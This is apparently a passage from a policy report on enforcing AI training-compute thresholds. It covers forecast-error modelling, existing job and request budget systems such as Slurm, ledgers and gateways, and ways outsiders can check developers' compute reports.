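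Another argument for a combination does not depend on companies escaping payment. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) studied companies that don't know what standard a court will apply after an accident. More care lowers a company's expected bill in two ways, by making accidents cheaper and by making a finding of negligence less likely. Depending on how uncertain the standard is, a company may take too much care or too little. They argue that a safety rule set in advance can correct some of these mistakes, and that it should be less strict than a rule used alone. In a comment on the paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) call this a conjecture and add a mild premise to complete the argument.

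Developers near 10^25 FLOP face similar uncertainty because the EU's rules do not make fully clear which work counts toward the threshold, or how likely a developer must be to cross it before it must notify. Some will notify unnecessarily or train a smaller model to be safe, while others will risk breaking the rules. The regulator could remove much of this doubt by ruling early on how it would count a planned run, and it would not need the power to refuse the run.

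Timing also depends on what officials can learn and undo later. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model an activity that affects other people in ways that become clearer only once it has begun, when it is hard to undo. They ask how a regulator should combine approval with later review, and when it should promise not to review at all. The effects of AI training also become clearer only after it starts, but how hard they are to undo depends on where the weights are. A developer can delete a model that it keeps on one secure cluster, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. This suggests a strict check before release, and one before training only for models that might be dangerous or easy to steal while still inside the company.

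Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare liability, withdrawal and authorisation for activities that companies experiment with. They conclude that authorisation should be lenient wherever regulators use it. They also find that liability can discourage activities with large benefits for others, and recommend removing it in those cases. A developer could cite the argument for lenient authorisation against a strict compute cap, but that argument is weaker if officials can't withdraw a model after something goes wrong.

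Economists disagree about whether approval should protect a company from later penalties. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that it sometimes should, because the fear of lawsuits can deter innovation that benefits society more than it benefits the company. Shavell argues that it should not, because courts can examine more aspects of a company's behaviour at reasonable cost than regulators can. His objection seems especially strong for compute, because an official who has approved a planned number of operations has learned almost nothing about the training data, the security of the weights or how the company will use the model.

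### A model of errors in the estimate

The economic papers do not cover how accurate a forecast has to be before blocking makes sense. A small mathematical model can help, but its numbers are only illustrative because nobody has published a measurement of the error in developers' forecasts.

Let E be the estimated compute and C the true total:

C = E × e^ε

Here ε is a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The ratio of the true total to the estimate is therefore lognormal, so the true total is as likely to be twice the estimate as half of it. The model assumes that the developer is honest and that everyone agrees which operations to count.

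With σ = 0.15, 95% of true totals fall between about 25% below the estimate and 34% above it, which is close to the 30% error that the European Commission tolerates. With σ = 0.354, 95% fall within a factor of two of the estimate.

For a limit L, the chance that a job exceeds it is:

P(C > L) = 1 − Φ(ln(L ÷ E) ÷ σ)

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations above the mean. For an estimate E of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a limit L of 10^25 FLOP, ln(L ÷ E) is about 0.105. If σ = 0.15, that is 0.70 standard deviations, and an official who admits the job has a 24% chance of missing an exceedance. If σ = 0.354, it is 0.30 standard deviations and the chance is 38%.

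| Estimate (FLOP) | Chance of exceeding 10^25, σ = 0.15 | Chance of exceeding 10^25, σ = 0.354 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | Almost zero | 2.5% |
| 7 × 10^24 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 8 × 10^24 | 7% | 26% |
| 9 × 10^24 | 24% | 38% |
| 10^25 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 74% | 61% |

To miss fewer jobs that exceed the limit, the regulator can add a safety margin to each compute estimate and admit a job only if the total is within the limit. Keeping the chance of a miss to 5% requires a margin of 28% of the estimate at the better accuracy, so the regulator can admit only jobs estimated below about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. At the worse accuracy, the margin is 79% and the highest admissible estimate is about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

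Either rule would block the job estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, probably wrongly, because the job has a 76% chance of staying within the limit at the better accuracy and a 62% chance at the worse one. A job estimated just above the cut-off has an almost 95% chance of staying within the limit.

Whether 5% is a sensible target depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let H be the harm from a missed exceedance and W the harm from a wrongful block. If p is the chance of exceeding the limit, refusing the job does less expected harm when:

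p × H > (1 − p) × W

A regulator that refuses every job with more than a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold is treating a missed exceedance as at least 19 times as bad as a wrongful block. Refusing the job estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP requires a ratio of only about three at the better accuracy, or 1.6 at the worse one. Someone who thinks a slightly oversized run could cause a catastrophe will easily accept the 19-to-1 ratio, but someone who thinks nothing changes at exactly 10^25 FLOP will not.

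### Who pays for the safety margin

Without a margin, the public bears the risk of forecasting errors. A margin shifts most of the burden to developers, because the largest run they can plan falls from 10^25 FLOP to 7.8 × 10^24 or 5.6 × 10^24, which is 22% or 44% less than the law appears to allow. Their customers also lose whatever the larger models would have offered.

Setting the same margin for every developer would be unfair to those that forecast well. If the regulator based each developer's margin on its forecasting record, a company that improved from the worse accuracy to the better could plan runs about 40% larger. This would reward careful measurement, but new companies with no record would get the widest margin and be limited to the smallest runs.

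A margin also gives developers a reason to understate their estimates. If a company reports 10% less than it expects, and the reported figure is at the cut-off for σ = 0.15, its real chance of exceeding the limit is about 17% instead of 5%. The regulator could widen the margin to compensate, but this would also penalise honest companies.

### Adding a meter

If a cluster operator counts operations during the run and stops the job at the limit, the regulator doesn't have to rely on the estimate alone. It can admit any job with an estimate of up to 10^25 FLOP and refuse only plans that are clearly too large. Computing centres that keep reservation ledgers already estimate a job's usage at the start and measure it later.

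With a perfect meter, no job passes the limit, so the 24% and 38% become the chances that the run stops before it is finished. In the model, the runs that hit the limit would have needed an average of about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to finish with the more accurate estimates, and 1.3 × 10^25 with the less accurate ones.

Stopping a training run at 10^25 FLOP puts about $7 million of chip time at risk, at the price Heim and Koessler assume. The developer may still have a usable model in the last saved version. It would probably perform worse than a model from a run planned to end at that point, because developers usually make progressively smaller changes to the parameters as the planned end approaches.

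A developer that tracks its compute use during a run can often avoid this. Suppose it has used 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP halfway through a run, which puts it on course for 1.1 × 10^25. It has 4.5 × 10^24 left before it reaches the 10^25 threshold, enough for about 82% of the remaining plan. If it shortens the run then, it can finish properly with about 9% less training than it intended. Forecasting errors therefore do much less harm when developers find them early.

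Most developers planning a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would surely prefer a 24% risk of not finishing it to certain refusal. Metering also shifts the burden of errors from everyone near the limit to the developers whose runs grow.

Real meters are also imprecise. If 95% of a meter's readings were within about 10% of the truth (σ = 0.05), a regulator that wanted no more than a 5% chance of exceeding the limit would have to stop jobs at a reading of about 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Even so, developers could use more compute than the 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP they could plan for under a forecast. The operator would still need to know which jobs belong to the same model.

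### What a final report corrects

A final report removes forecasting error, because the developer knows how long the run lasted and how much data it used. If 95% of final figures are within about 10% of the truth, a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP has about a 2% chance of having passed 10^25, compared with 24% if the same figure were a forecast with σ = 0.15.

Measurement error remains and may not be that small. If a developer's final figure has the same σ of 0.15, the chance is 24% again. Good records therefore matter as much as waiting until the job ends, though even perfect records would not show which operations the law counts.

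A final report also doesn't stop a developer from lying. Averaging more reports from the same developer won't correct a deliberate bias, so the regulator needs evidence that the developer doesn't control.

The other weakness of reporting afterwards is delay. Suppose a developer plans a 60-day run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the run uses 1.1 × 10^25. At a steady rate, the total passes the 10^25 threshold on about day 55. If the report is due 30 days after training ends, the regulator may not find out until day 90. For those 35 days, it has no reason to ask how well the developer is protecting the model. Requiring developers to notify the regulator during the run would shorten this gap without giving the regulator power to stop the job.

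Final reports could also be useful in court. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that judges could treat training compute as an indicator of whether a developer should have foreseen the harm its model caused. This would strengthen liability, but it would also give companies that expect it another reason to report a low figure.

### Is compute too weak a proxy to justify blocking?

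Some critics think these calculations measure the wrong thing, however precise they are. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a company that develops AI models, argues that thresholds work well when the measure is clearly and directly related to harm, as with low birth weight in infants or the risk of collision between aircraft and obstacles near airports. Training compute is much more loosely related to harm, because better data, better algorithms and later improvements can make a model more capable without a matching increase in compute. The risk also depends on how people use the model and what safeguards it has.

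Cohere points out that Falcon 180B, an open model with 180 billion parameters, performs worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. This compares the models' size rather than their training compute, and a small model trained on far more text can use a large share of the compute of a bigger one, so the example weakens the case for compute thresholds less than it seems to. Still, training compute is an imperfect guide to performance. According to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the lower figure, a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like an unimproved one trained with 2 × 10^25. This gap is much larger than the forecasting errors in the model above.

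Cohere also warns that developers could work around a threshold without reducing any risk, and that officials could spend too much time on large models while smaller ones cause harm. Shavell found the same weakness in any uniform standard, which is too strict for some parties and too lax for others.

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a poor measure of risk, but they think it works well as a first filter. Regulators in other fields use easily measured quantities in this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a fuller study of ecological risk only if the concentration of a contaminant passes a certain level. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to society. Neither number alone determines what the company must ultimately do. Heim and Koessler would use compute to choose which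 AI models to examine, and then test those models' capabilities to decide on safeguards.

Their reply justifies notices, final reports and even approval by a human examiner, but not automatic refusal, because then nobody investigates beyond the filter's result.

Supporters of a hard cap need a different defence. They can argue that compute is the best evidence available before training, when there is no model to test, and that some runs are so dangerous that society should accept many wrongful blocks to prevent one of them. A speed limit near a school also restricts careful drivers, but it is easier to justify because people have good evidence of how speed affects the risk to children, and drivers who slow down lose only a few minutes. Supporters of a compute cap would have to show that the danger from runs above the limit outweighs the loss of the lawful runs that officials would refuse.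 That is easier to argue for a limit far above the compute used to train any model that people already use safely than for one at 10^25 FLOP.

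## Working systems that block training jobs and model requests

Computing centres and companies already run software that enforces budgets automatically. It delays or rejects training jobs that would exceed the budget, and it returns an error for requests to a trained model made after the budget runs out. Automatic blocking is therefore technically feasible, but it works largely because the organisation that sets the budget also controls the machines.

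Designers of systems that block training jobs and model requests have to decide when to count usage against a limit, since nobody knows exactly how much a job or request will use until it finishes. Deducting an estimate in advance blocks some work that would have stayed within the limit, and counting usage afterwards lets some work exceed it.

### Reserving chip time before a job starts

*Budgets as code with Flyte, OpenLineage, and Marquez* (Prakash and Sahoo, 2026) describes a way to stop teams from overspending on a shared cluster. LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation group for open-source projects, published the design in January 2026. Prakash and Sahoo, engineers from Apple and Oracle, object to billing teams afterwards because the bill often arrives too late to prevent the overspending. Supporters of pre-authorisation object to reporting after a job runs for much the same reason.

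An administrator writes each budget as a file that sets out which jobs it covers, the period, the limit and how to enforce it. The limit is in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, so a job's GPU-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the running time. A job then goes through six steps:

1. The user submits the job with labels for the team, the cost centre and the environment. A job with missing labels breaks the policy, because the software couldn't tell which budget to charge.
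2. The software projects how much the job will use. In Prakash and Sahoo's example, 8 GPUs for 6 hours come to 48 GPU-hours.
3. It compares the projection with the balance in a ledger.
4. If the job fits, the software deducts 48 GPU-hours and admits the job in a single operation. Otherwise it denies or delays the job, and records the shortfall and when the job could next be eligible.
5. During a long job, it updates the ledger from periodic meter readings.
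6. When the job ends, it replaces the reservation with the GPU-hours the job really used. If the job took only five hours, 8 of the 48 GPU-hours go back into the balance.

The software has to reserve GPU-hours and admit the job in a single atomic step, so that no other job can get in between. Suppose a team has 60 GPU-hours left and two members each submit a 48-GPU-hour job at almost the same moment. If the software checks the balance first and deducts later, both checks find 60 GPU-hours and both jobs start. Together they use 96, which is 36 more than the team has. With atomic reservation, the first job reduces the balance to 12 before the software checks it for the second job, so the software rejects the second.

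Prakash and Sahoo describe a design but report no results from using it. A team could use the ledger's records to calculate how often the software denied jobs and how much reservations differed from actual use, but the post gives neither figure.

It also has no rule for a job that runs longer than projected. Prakash and Sahoo call a reservation a conservative upper bound on what a job will consume, but this is true only if something stops the job on time. If the first job in the example ran for nine hours instead of six, it would use 72 GPU-hours, more than the team's balance. Meter readings would show the overrun and the software could refuse the team's next job, but the team would already have exceeded its balance.

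### Slurm's two ways of enforcing a limit

Many supercomputing centres use the job scheduler Slurm. An administrator can limit the total resource-minutes that an account's jobs may use, according to *Resource Limits*, documentation from Slurm's developer, SchedMD. A limit of 48 GPU-hours, for example, would be 2,880 GPU-minutes.

If the administrator turns on limits alone, Slurm starts a job as long as the account hasn't reached its limit. When the account reaches it, Slurm kills the account's running jobs and starts no new ones. If the "safe" setting is also on, Slurm starts a job only if the account has enough of its limit left for the job to finish. It then won't kill the job over the account limit, even if the administrator lowers that limit while the job is running.

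The safe setting keeps Slurm from starting jobs it might have to kill partway, but it also blocks some jobs that would have finished. Suppose an account has 60 GPU-hours left and a user asks for 8 GPUs for up to nine hours, or 72 GPU-hours. Without the safe setting, the job starts, and Slurm kills it if it is still running after seven and a half hours. With the safe setting, the job doesn't start, even if it would have finished in seven hours and used only 56 GPU-hours.

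A separate Slurm limit caps the total time that an account's running jobs could still use, based on the time limits their users requested. Slurm holds back new jobs until enough of that time becomes free.

Slurm may not always stop jobs as its documentation describes. In *Terminating Jobs based on GrpTRESMins* (2023), a thread on the Slurm users' mailing list, a user reported setting a very small account limit and starting a job that exceeded it. The job kept running until he killed it by hand, although Slurm refused new jobs afterwards. Nielsen (2023), replying in the thread, thought Slurm added a job's usage to its database only when the job finished. This was one user's test on a rented cloud cluster, and a wrong setting could explain the result. Still, an operator who relied on a running count of usage to enforce a legal limit would need to test that jobs stopped when they reached it.

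Slurm's recorded usage also decays over time. According to the documentation, the administrator chooses the half-life and can also reset the usage periodically. Decay makes sense for sharing a machine, because a team that used a lot last year shouldn't have to wait forever, but it would make the record useless for a legal total. With a half-life of seven days, the recorded usage of a 60-day training run on a constant number of chips would never exceed about ten days' worth. Administrators can turn the decay off for some classes of job, and anyone adapting Slurm to a compute threshold would have to do so.

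### A budget that an AI agent cannot change

In *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) built a system in which AI agents reproduced the experiments in 1,000 published papers and turned them into research tasks for other agents. The researchers had reason not to trust the agents, which ran unsupervised, sometimes for hundreds of turns, so they put the compute budget in a separate program called Nexus instead of just telling each agent to be careful.

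An agent can't start a job on the cluster directly. It writes a short file requesting a number of GPUs, and Nexus checks the request against the project's remaining GPU-hours, the number of GPUs it may hold at once and the kinds of machine it may use. If the request passes, Nexus sends the job to the cluster. When the job finishes, Nexus deducts the GPU-hours it used from the project's budget. Once the budget runs out, the agent can't submit more jobs and has to finish with the results it has.

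Jobs also have a time limit. During a long job, Nexus regularly copies the latest logs and wakes the agent, which can continue or cancel the run. If the agent doesn't respond, the job continues. These reviews are meant to catch broken experiments early, for example when the training error is growing. They save budget but don't make runtime predictions more accurate.

Each paper could use up to 70 GPU-hours, but the median paper used only 0.4, and all 1,000 together used 2,286. At most 32 papers can have used their full allowance, since 33 would have needed 2,310 GPU-hours. Individual stages of the work had smaller budgets, which agents may have reached more often. Nexus shows that a budget outside the agent's control can work across a large number of jobs, but it provides little evidence about projects that need almost exactly what they are allowed. Those projects account for most of the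 difficulties with a legal threshold.

When the cluster interrupts a job, the job starts again from the beginning on another machine, and Nexus charges the project only for completed work. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do research on language models, has a stricter rule. Each agent gets 100 launches, and a launch counts once its GPU work has begun, even if the run then crashes. If the software can't yet determine whether GPU work began, it holds the launch in reserve.

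Under a compute threshold, Nexus's rule would be fair to a developer whose lost work contributed nothing to the model. But a developer that saved the model just before an interruption would benefit from training that wasn't counted. The stricter rule closes that loophole, though it overstates the compute used to produce the finished model.

### When a job outlasts its estimate

| System | Check before the job starts | If the job runs longer than expected |
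|---|---|---|
| Budgets as code | Projected GPU-hours fit the balance | Meter readings update the ledger, but no rule stops the job |
| Slurm with ordinary limits | The account has not reached its limit | Slurm should kill the job when the account reaches its limit |
| Slurm with the safe setting | The time the user requested fits the account's limit | The job ends at the requested time, whatever the account has left |
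| Nexus | The job fits the remaining GPU-hours and the project's other limits | The job stops at its own time limit, or earlier if the agent cancels it |

A job that stops at a limit can lose its results. At the University of Manchester, Slurm sends a job a signal to shut down, then kills it 30 seconds later if it is still running, according to the university's *Short Jobs and Time Limits (Slurm)*. Some programs use the warning to save their work, but the university cautions that most just exit and may leave an incomplete or corrupt file.

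Thirty seconds is also very little time to save a large model. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, so saving them in that time would require writing 27 gigabytes per second. Regular saves during the run would limit how much work is lost.

A budget can reserve time to finish a job properly. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), AI planners budgeted 43,199 GPU-seconds (about 12 GPU-hours) for training a model to turn questions into database queries. One planner reserved 1,800 GPU-seconds for saving and cleaning up, and at least 3,000 for producing and reloading the final output. Training could use only the remainder, calculated from measured use. A limit in FLOP would need a much smaller reserve, because copying weights to storage takes time but almost no arithmetic.

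Software can adjust the budget after each stage of a project. *Resource-sharing Policy in Multi-tenant Scientific Workflow-as-a-Service Cloud Platform* (2019) divides a budget among the tasks in a scientific workflow using estimated runtimes. When a task finishes, the software calculates its actual cost and adjusts the amounts for later tasks to keep the total within budget. An AI developer with a limit of 10^25 FLOP might allot 8 × 10^24 to pre-training and 2 × 10^24 to later training. If pre-training used 8.6 × 10^24, the later stages would have 1.4 × 10^24 left. This works well when the overrun comes early and the remaining stages can shrink, but it can't help if the last stage overruns.

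### How limits change the estimates users give

Users choose their time estimates partly according to what happens if they are wrong. When a scheduler kills jobs at the requested time, a careful user asks for more time than the job should need. This has little downside for the user if nobody charges for unused time, but if the scheduler also counts requested time against the account's budget, a larger request may have to wait. Slurm can also refuse a job at submission if the user requests more than the maximum job length, so someone with a longer calculation has to divide it into several jobs.

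Padding can delay other people's work even when there is enough budget for everyone. Suppose a team has 100 GPU-hours, one member reserves 60 but will use only 30, and a colleague needs 50. The colleague's job has to wait, although both jobs together would use only 80. When the first job ends, its unused reservation goes back into the ledger, leaving 70 GPU-hours, and the colleague's job can start.

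A legal cap on one model would be less flexible, because there might be no other job whose unused reservation could make room for a refused run.

Supercomputer logs could show how large users' errors are, because a scheduler can record both the time requested and the time taken. SchedMD's documentation gives the rules but no data on how users respond to them, and Prakash and Sahoo report no error figures from their ledger. The direction of the errors is therefore easier to predict than their size.

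Two of the AI projects give a little evidence on how planned compute compares with actual use. The median paper in Lu and colleagues' project used less than 1% of its cap, but the cap was the same for every paper and wasn't meant as a forecast. In the database-query experiment, one planner had nearly all of the 12 GPU-hours available, but the main training run ended after 500 updates because the model met an early-stopping rule. A pilot run had used only 284 GPU-seconds. The main run's compute use depended on how quickly the model learned, which the planner couldn't know beforehand.

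Even a large study of job logs could mislead if applied to frontier training, because most jobs are small. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a scheduler from the Chinese company ZTE, reports that more than 90% of jobs on very large AI clusters use fewer than eight GPUs. Those jobs use less than a tenth of the GPU time, while jobs with 256 GPUs or more use over half. An average error across all jobs would therefore mostly reflect short experiments, which people plan much less carefully than a run costing millions of dollars.

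The incentives would also differ, because a developer near a legal limit benefits from a low estimate rather than a padded one. A regulator could discourage low estimates by stopping each run at the figure the developer declared instead of at the legal limit. A developer that declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP to get easy approval would then be unable to finish a run that needed 9 × 10^24. But developers who were honestly unsure how much compute they needed would have to declare a higher figure, which might take them over the limit.

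### Why the compute for a request is uncertain

The laws that set training thresholds attach no duties to inference compute, as Ansari found, but companies already limit inference for their own reasons. For every request, they have to estimate how much compute the answer will take without knowing how long it will be. A language model writes one token at a time, usually until it produces a token that marks the end of the answer. Before it starts, only the length of the prompt and the maximum length of the answer are known.

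At two operations per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters uses roughly 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If the software allows for an answer of 8,000 tokens, it reserves about 1.12 × 10^15 FLOP. If the model then writes 1,000 tokens, it uses 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, an eighth of the reservation.

Reserving compute for each request mainly limits how many requests can run at once. Suppose the remaining budget is 1.12 × 10^17 FLOP, enough for 800 answers of 1,000 tokens. The software can admit only 100 requests at the same time, because it reserves eight times the compute that each of these answers uses. When an answer finishes, the unused seven-eighths of its reservation becomes available again, so a slower stream of requests could still use nearly the whole budget.

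The error is smaller for long prompts, whose length the software knows in advance. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the software would reserve enough for 18,000 tokens and the model would process 11,000, so the reservation would be about 1.6 times too large instead of eight times. (These figures leave out attention, and also the savings when a model reuses its work on an earlier prompt.)

The operator could lower the maximum answer length, but then some answers would stop halfway. It could instead charge for each token as the model writes it, but an answer would still stop halfway if the budget ran out. Both working gateways described below avoid this problem by letting answers finish.

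### How gateways limit spending on requests

PayPal's employees and applications reach AI models through a gateway, a program that checks each request before passing it to a model. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gateway serves more than 12,000 developers and handles about 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models. If a 70-billion-parameter model processed all those tokens from scratch, it would use about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP a day and pass 10^25 FLOP in roughly a year. The true figure could be much lower or higher, since the models differ in size and the gateway often lets them reuse earlier work on a prompt.

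When a developer sends a request, the gateway identifies the developer and the model, then looks up how much the developer has spent in the current day, week or month. If the recorded spending has reached a limit that covers the model, the gateway blocks the request. Otherwise it forwards it. When the answer ends, the gateway reads how many tokens of each kind the model used, multiplies each count by its price and adds the cost to the developer's total.

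The gateway adds a request's cost to the total only when the request ends, so several requests can pass the check before any of their costs are recorded. Suppose a developer has spent $99.90 of a $100 limit and a coding agent sends 50 requests at once, each of which will cost 4.5 cents. The recorded total is still below $100 at each check, so all 50 can go through, bringing the total to $102.15 before the gateway blocks the next request.

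*Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes the same choice in a system for university researchers. If a project exceeds its budget while a model is generating a response, the response continues and the gateway rejects the project's next request.

Small overruns like these rarely matter, because one answer uses a tiny part of the budget. Recording compute afterwards would work much less well for training, where a single job can use up the entire legal limit. The job might finish before the software added its compute to the ledger, which would be too late to block it.

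PayPal's gateway also warns people before it blocks them, typically by email at 90% of their allowance. A block can apply to one group of models, so a developer who has used up the budget for the most expensive models can still use the others. Business unit managers can request a higher limit, but they can't approve their own requests.

The gateway's designers had trouble keeping complete records. They first sent usage data through an in-memory queue, which silently lost records when it filled up, when a server shut down or when a user disconnected early. They now write the records to the log of the program that carries the traffic, which also captures interrupted requests. A regulator should expect similar faults in compute meters, and lost records always make the total too low.

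When part of the gateway fails, designers have to choose between stopping work and losing control of spending. PayPal's gateway rejects requests if it can't evaluate an enforced spending rule. Prakash and Sahoo's design likewise admits no jobs when the ledger is unavailable. Since leaving large clusters idle is expensive, a system that enforces legal compute thresholds would probably need a backup ledger or a rule for emergency approval.

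### Applying these systems to a legal threshold

Any of these ledgers would need a way to convert GPU-hours or money to FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 7 million hours on H100 chips come to almost exactly 10^25 FLOP, while the same number of hours on the older A100 comes to about 3.1 × 10^24. If the H100 run reached 50% utilisation, it would total about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, but the ledger entry would be the same. A limit in GPU-hours would therefore favour developers with faster chips and more efficient software.

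Weighting helps with the first of these problems. The gateway for university researchers multiplies tokens by a factor for each model, so that cheap models use less of a project's budget. A compute ledger could similarly multiply GPU-hours by each chip's peak speed, but it would still need a measured utilisation figure. Spending is an even rougher guide to compute, because companies often charge several times as much for an output token as for an input token, although the two take a similar amount of arithmetic.

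Some existing limits wouldn't count a training run's total compute. Kant gives each customer a quota for how many GPUs of each type they can hold at once, but doesn't limit the total compute they use over time. Daily, weekly and monthly limits have a similar gap, because a run that continues into the next period gets a new allowance.

A legal ledger would also have to cover every data centre that worked on the model. Suppose two cloud companies each check a developer's job against a limit of 10^25 FLOP, and each job needs 6 × 10^24. Both companies would admit their job, and the model's total would reach 1.2 × 10^25. The same error occurs when two jobs draw on the same balance. A shared ledger that checks the limit and reserves the compute in one atomic step would prevent it, if both jobs named the same model. In the existing systems, users or their employers supply the labels, so a developer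 could avoid the check by renaming a run.

The regulator could at least ignore most jobs, unless they were parts of a larger run. A developer using 256 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so only much larger jobs could pass the threshold in a few months. Checking those would involve few customers.

Control of the machines is a bigger obstacle. In SchedMD's *timelimit beyond 10 days for single job* (2023), a support engineer explains that ordinary Slurm users can't extend a job past the maximum time, but an administrator can. This is useful at a university, because the administrator works for the organisation that set the limit. If an AI developer owns the cluster, the administrator works for the company the law is supposed to restrain. A cloud company is better placed to enforce a limit on its customers, though it may not want to turn away a large customer.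 Limits built into the chips could make overrides harder wherever the cluster is.

Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about inference. He reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it and judged that the technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial use. But he rated none of them adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself.

Mistakes also do much less harm under ordinary budgets than they would with frontier runs. At Prakash and Sahoo's quoted price, the 48-GPU-hour job costs $188.78. Wrongly blocking a job might delay an experiment until the next day, and missing an overrun costs the computing centre some money. Success with these budgets doesn't show that automatic refusal would be accurate enough to enforce a legal cap.

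PayPal's gateway first runs a new limit in "shadow mode", in which it calculates what it would have blocked but lets every request through. A regulator could test a compute threshold the same way, by recording a decision on each run's estimate before training, letting every run proceed, and checking the decisions against the measured totals afterwards. It could then count the runs it would have wrongly blocked and those it would have approved that exceeded the threshold. The counts would be only a first approximation, because developers might estimate more carefully, or less honestly, once the regulator could actually refuse runs.

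## How outsiders can check estimates and reports

A regulator that doubts a developer's compute figure can compare it with records held by others, such as a cloud company's bills or a utility's electricity readings. These records can show that the figure is several times too low, but they rarely show whether a job near the threshold crossed it. Researchers can also recognise training from chips' power use, even when it is disguised, but so far only on small groups of chips. A meter inside each chip would be the most direct check, but reviewers in 2026 knew of no working prototype.

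### Comparing a developer's own figures

If a developer has to submit both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, it has to falsify both consistently to hide compute. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten between the two as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by about a factor of two, which is much less than the gap this test allows.

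If the hardware-based estimate is correct and the developer understates only the architecture-based one, the largest understatement that would pass depends on how the two estimates would have compared if both were honest. The table also shows the effect on the geometric mean of the two estimates, which Erben and colleagues propose as the official figure.

| Honest architecture-based estimate | Largest understatement within a tenfold gap | Resulting understatement of the geometric mean | Largest understatement within a twofold gap |
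|---|---|---|---|
| Half the hardware-based estimate | 5 times | 2.2 times | None |
| Equal to it | 10 times | 3.2 times | 2 times |
| Twice the hardware-based estimate | 20 times | 4.5 times | 4 times |

For example, a developer that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP could report that figure as its hardware-based estimate and 3.1 × 10^24 as its architecture-based one. The two estimates differ by just under a factor of ten, and their geometric mean is 9.6 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. An official who looked at the hardware-based figure alone would see that it is above the threshold, so the regulator shouldn't rely on the average when the two estimates are far apart.

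Flagging any report that differs from an outside estimate by more than a factor of two would catch more false reports, but it would also flag some honest ones, including at least one in the 23-model comparison. A regulator could ask for an explanation of any gap that large and investigate only if the explanation is poor.

A bigger weakness is that the developer supplies all the inputs. If it reports only a quarter of its chip-hours and a quarter of its tokens, the two estimates still agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates can't detect this kind of fraud, because a direct check would need access to the hardware.

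Outsiders can at least test a detailed declaration. *EngGPT2* (2026), a developer's paper on its own language model, declares a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The main phase took about 23 days on up to 512 GPUs, at about 21% average utilisation. If the chips were A100s, they could have performed at most 6.7 × 10^22 operations at that utilisation, which fits the declared 5.5 × 10^22 for pre-training. If they were H100s, the maximum would be nearly four times the declared figure, so an outsider also needs to know the type of chip.

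The same paper gives about 12,000 GPU-hours for a later phase, but 64 GPUs running for 7 days can provide at most 10,752. The discrepancy is probably due to rounding and makes no difference here, since even a hundredfold error would leave the model below 10^25 FLOP.

### Electricity as a third estimate

Erben and colleagues also suggest checking compute figures against chip-hours inferred from the energy used in training. The EU AI Act already requires developers to document their models' known or estimated energy consumption.

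Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, or 1 kilowatt per chip. On that basis, a run that used 7 gigawatt-hours took about 7 million chip-hours. With 16-bit numbers and 20–60% utilisation, it would have performed between 5 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the energy figure doesn't show whether the run passed 10^25. But a developer that declared 10^25 FLOP after using 70 gigawatt-hours would need to explain the large discrepancy, because even 20% utilisation would give 5 × 10^25.

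An energy figure is useful for checking a compute estimate only if it is measured separately. If a developer calculates it by multiplying chip-hours by the chip's rated power, the figure will repeat any error in the chip-hours. A utility's meter is independent of the developer, but it usually covers a whole site, including inference and other customers' work. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari found no published measurement of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training.

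### What cloud companies already record

Cloud companies need to know how many chips each customer rents, and for how long, to bill them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used privacy policies and interviews with commercial providers to study what other data the companies keep.

| Record | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
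| Chips rented and hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and network traffic across the cluster | Yes | Partly, by changing the work, which would probably slow it down |
| Activity of the chips and memory in each machine | Some do | Partly, in the same way |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Does not apply |

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for converting such records into a number of operations. In the simplest version, the provider makes a hardware-based estimate with an assumed utilisation. A more precise version uses measured chip activity, memory traffic or power. Power measurements need calibrating for each type of chip because power doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations.

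The result is the customer's total compute, which is only an upper bound on the compute used in any one training run. For example, a customer that rents 16,384 H100s for 90 days and runs them at 40% utilisation uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The customer could have trained one very large model, trained six models of 8 × 10^24 FLOP each, or used the chips mostly to answer users' requests. An official who saw only the total would not know whether any model had passed 10^25 FLOP.

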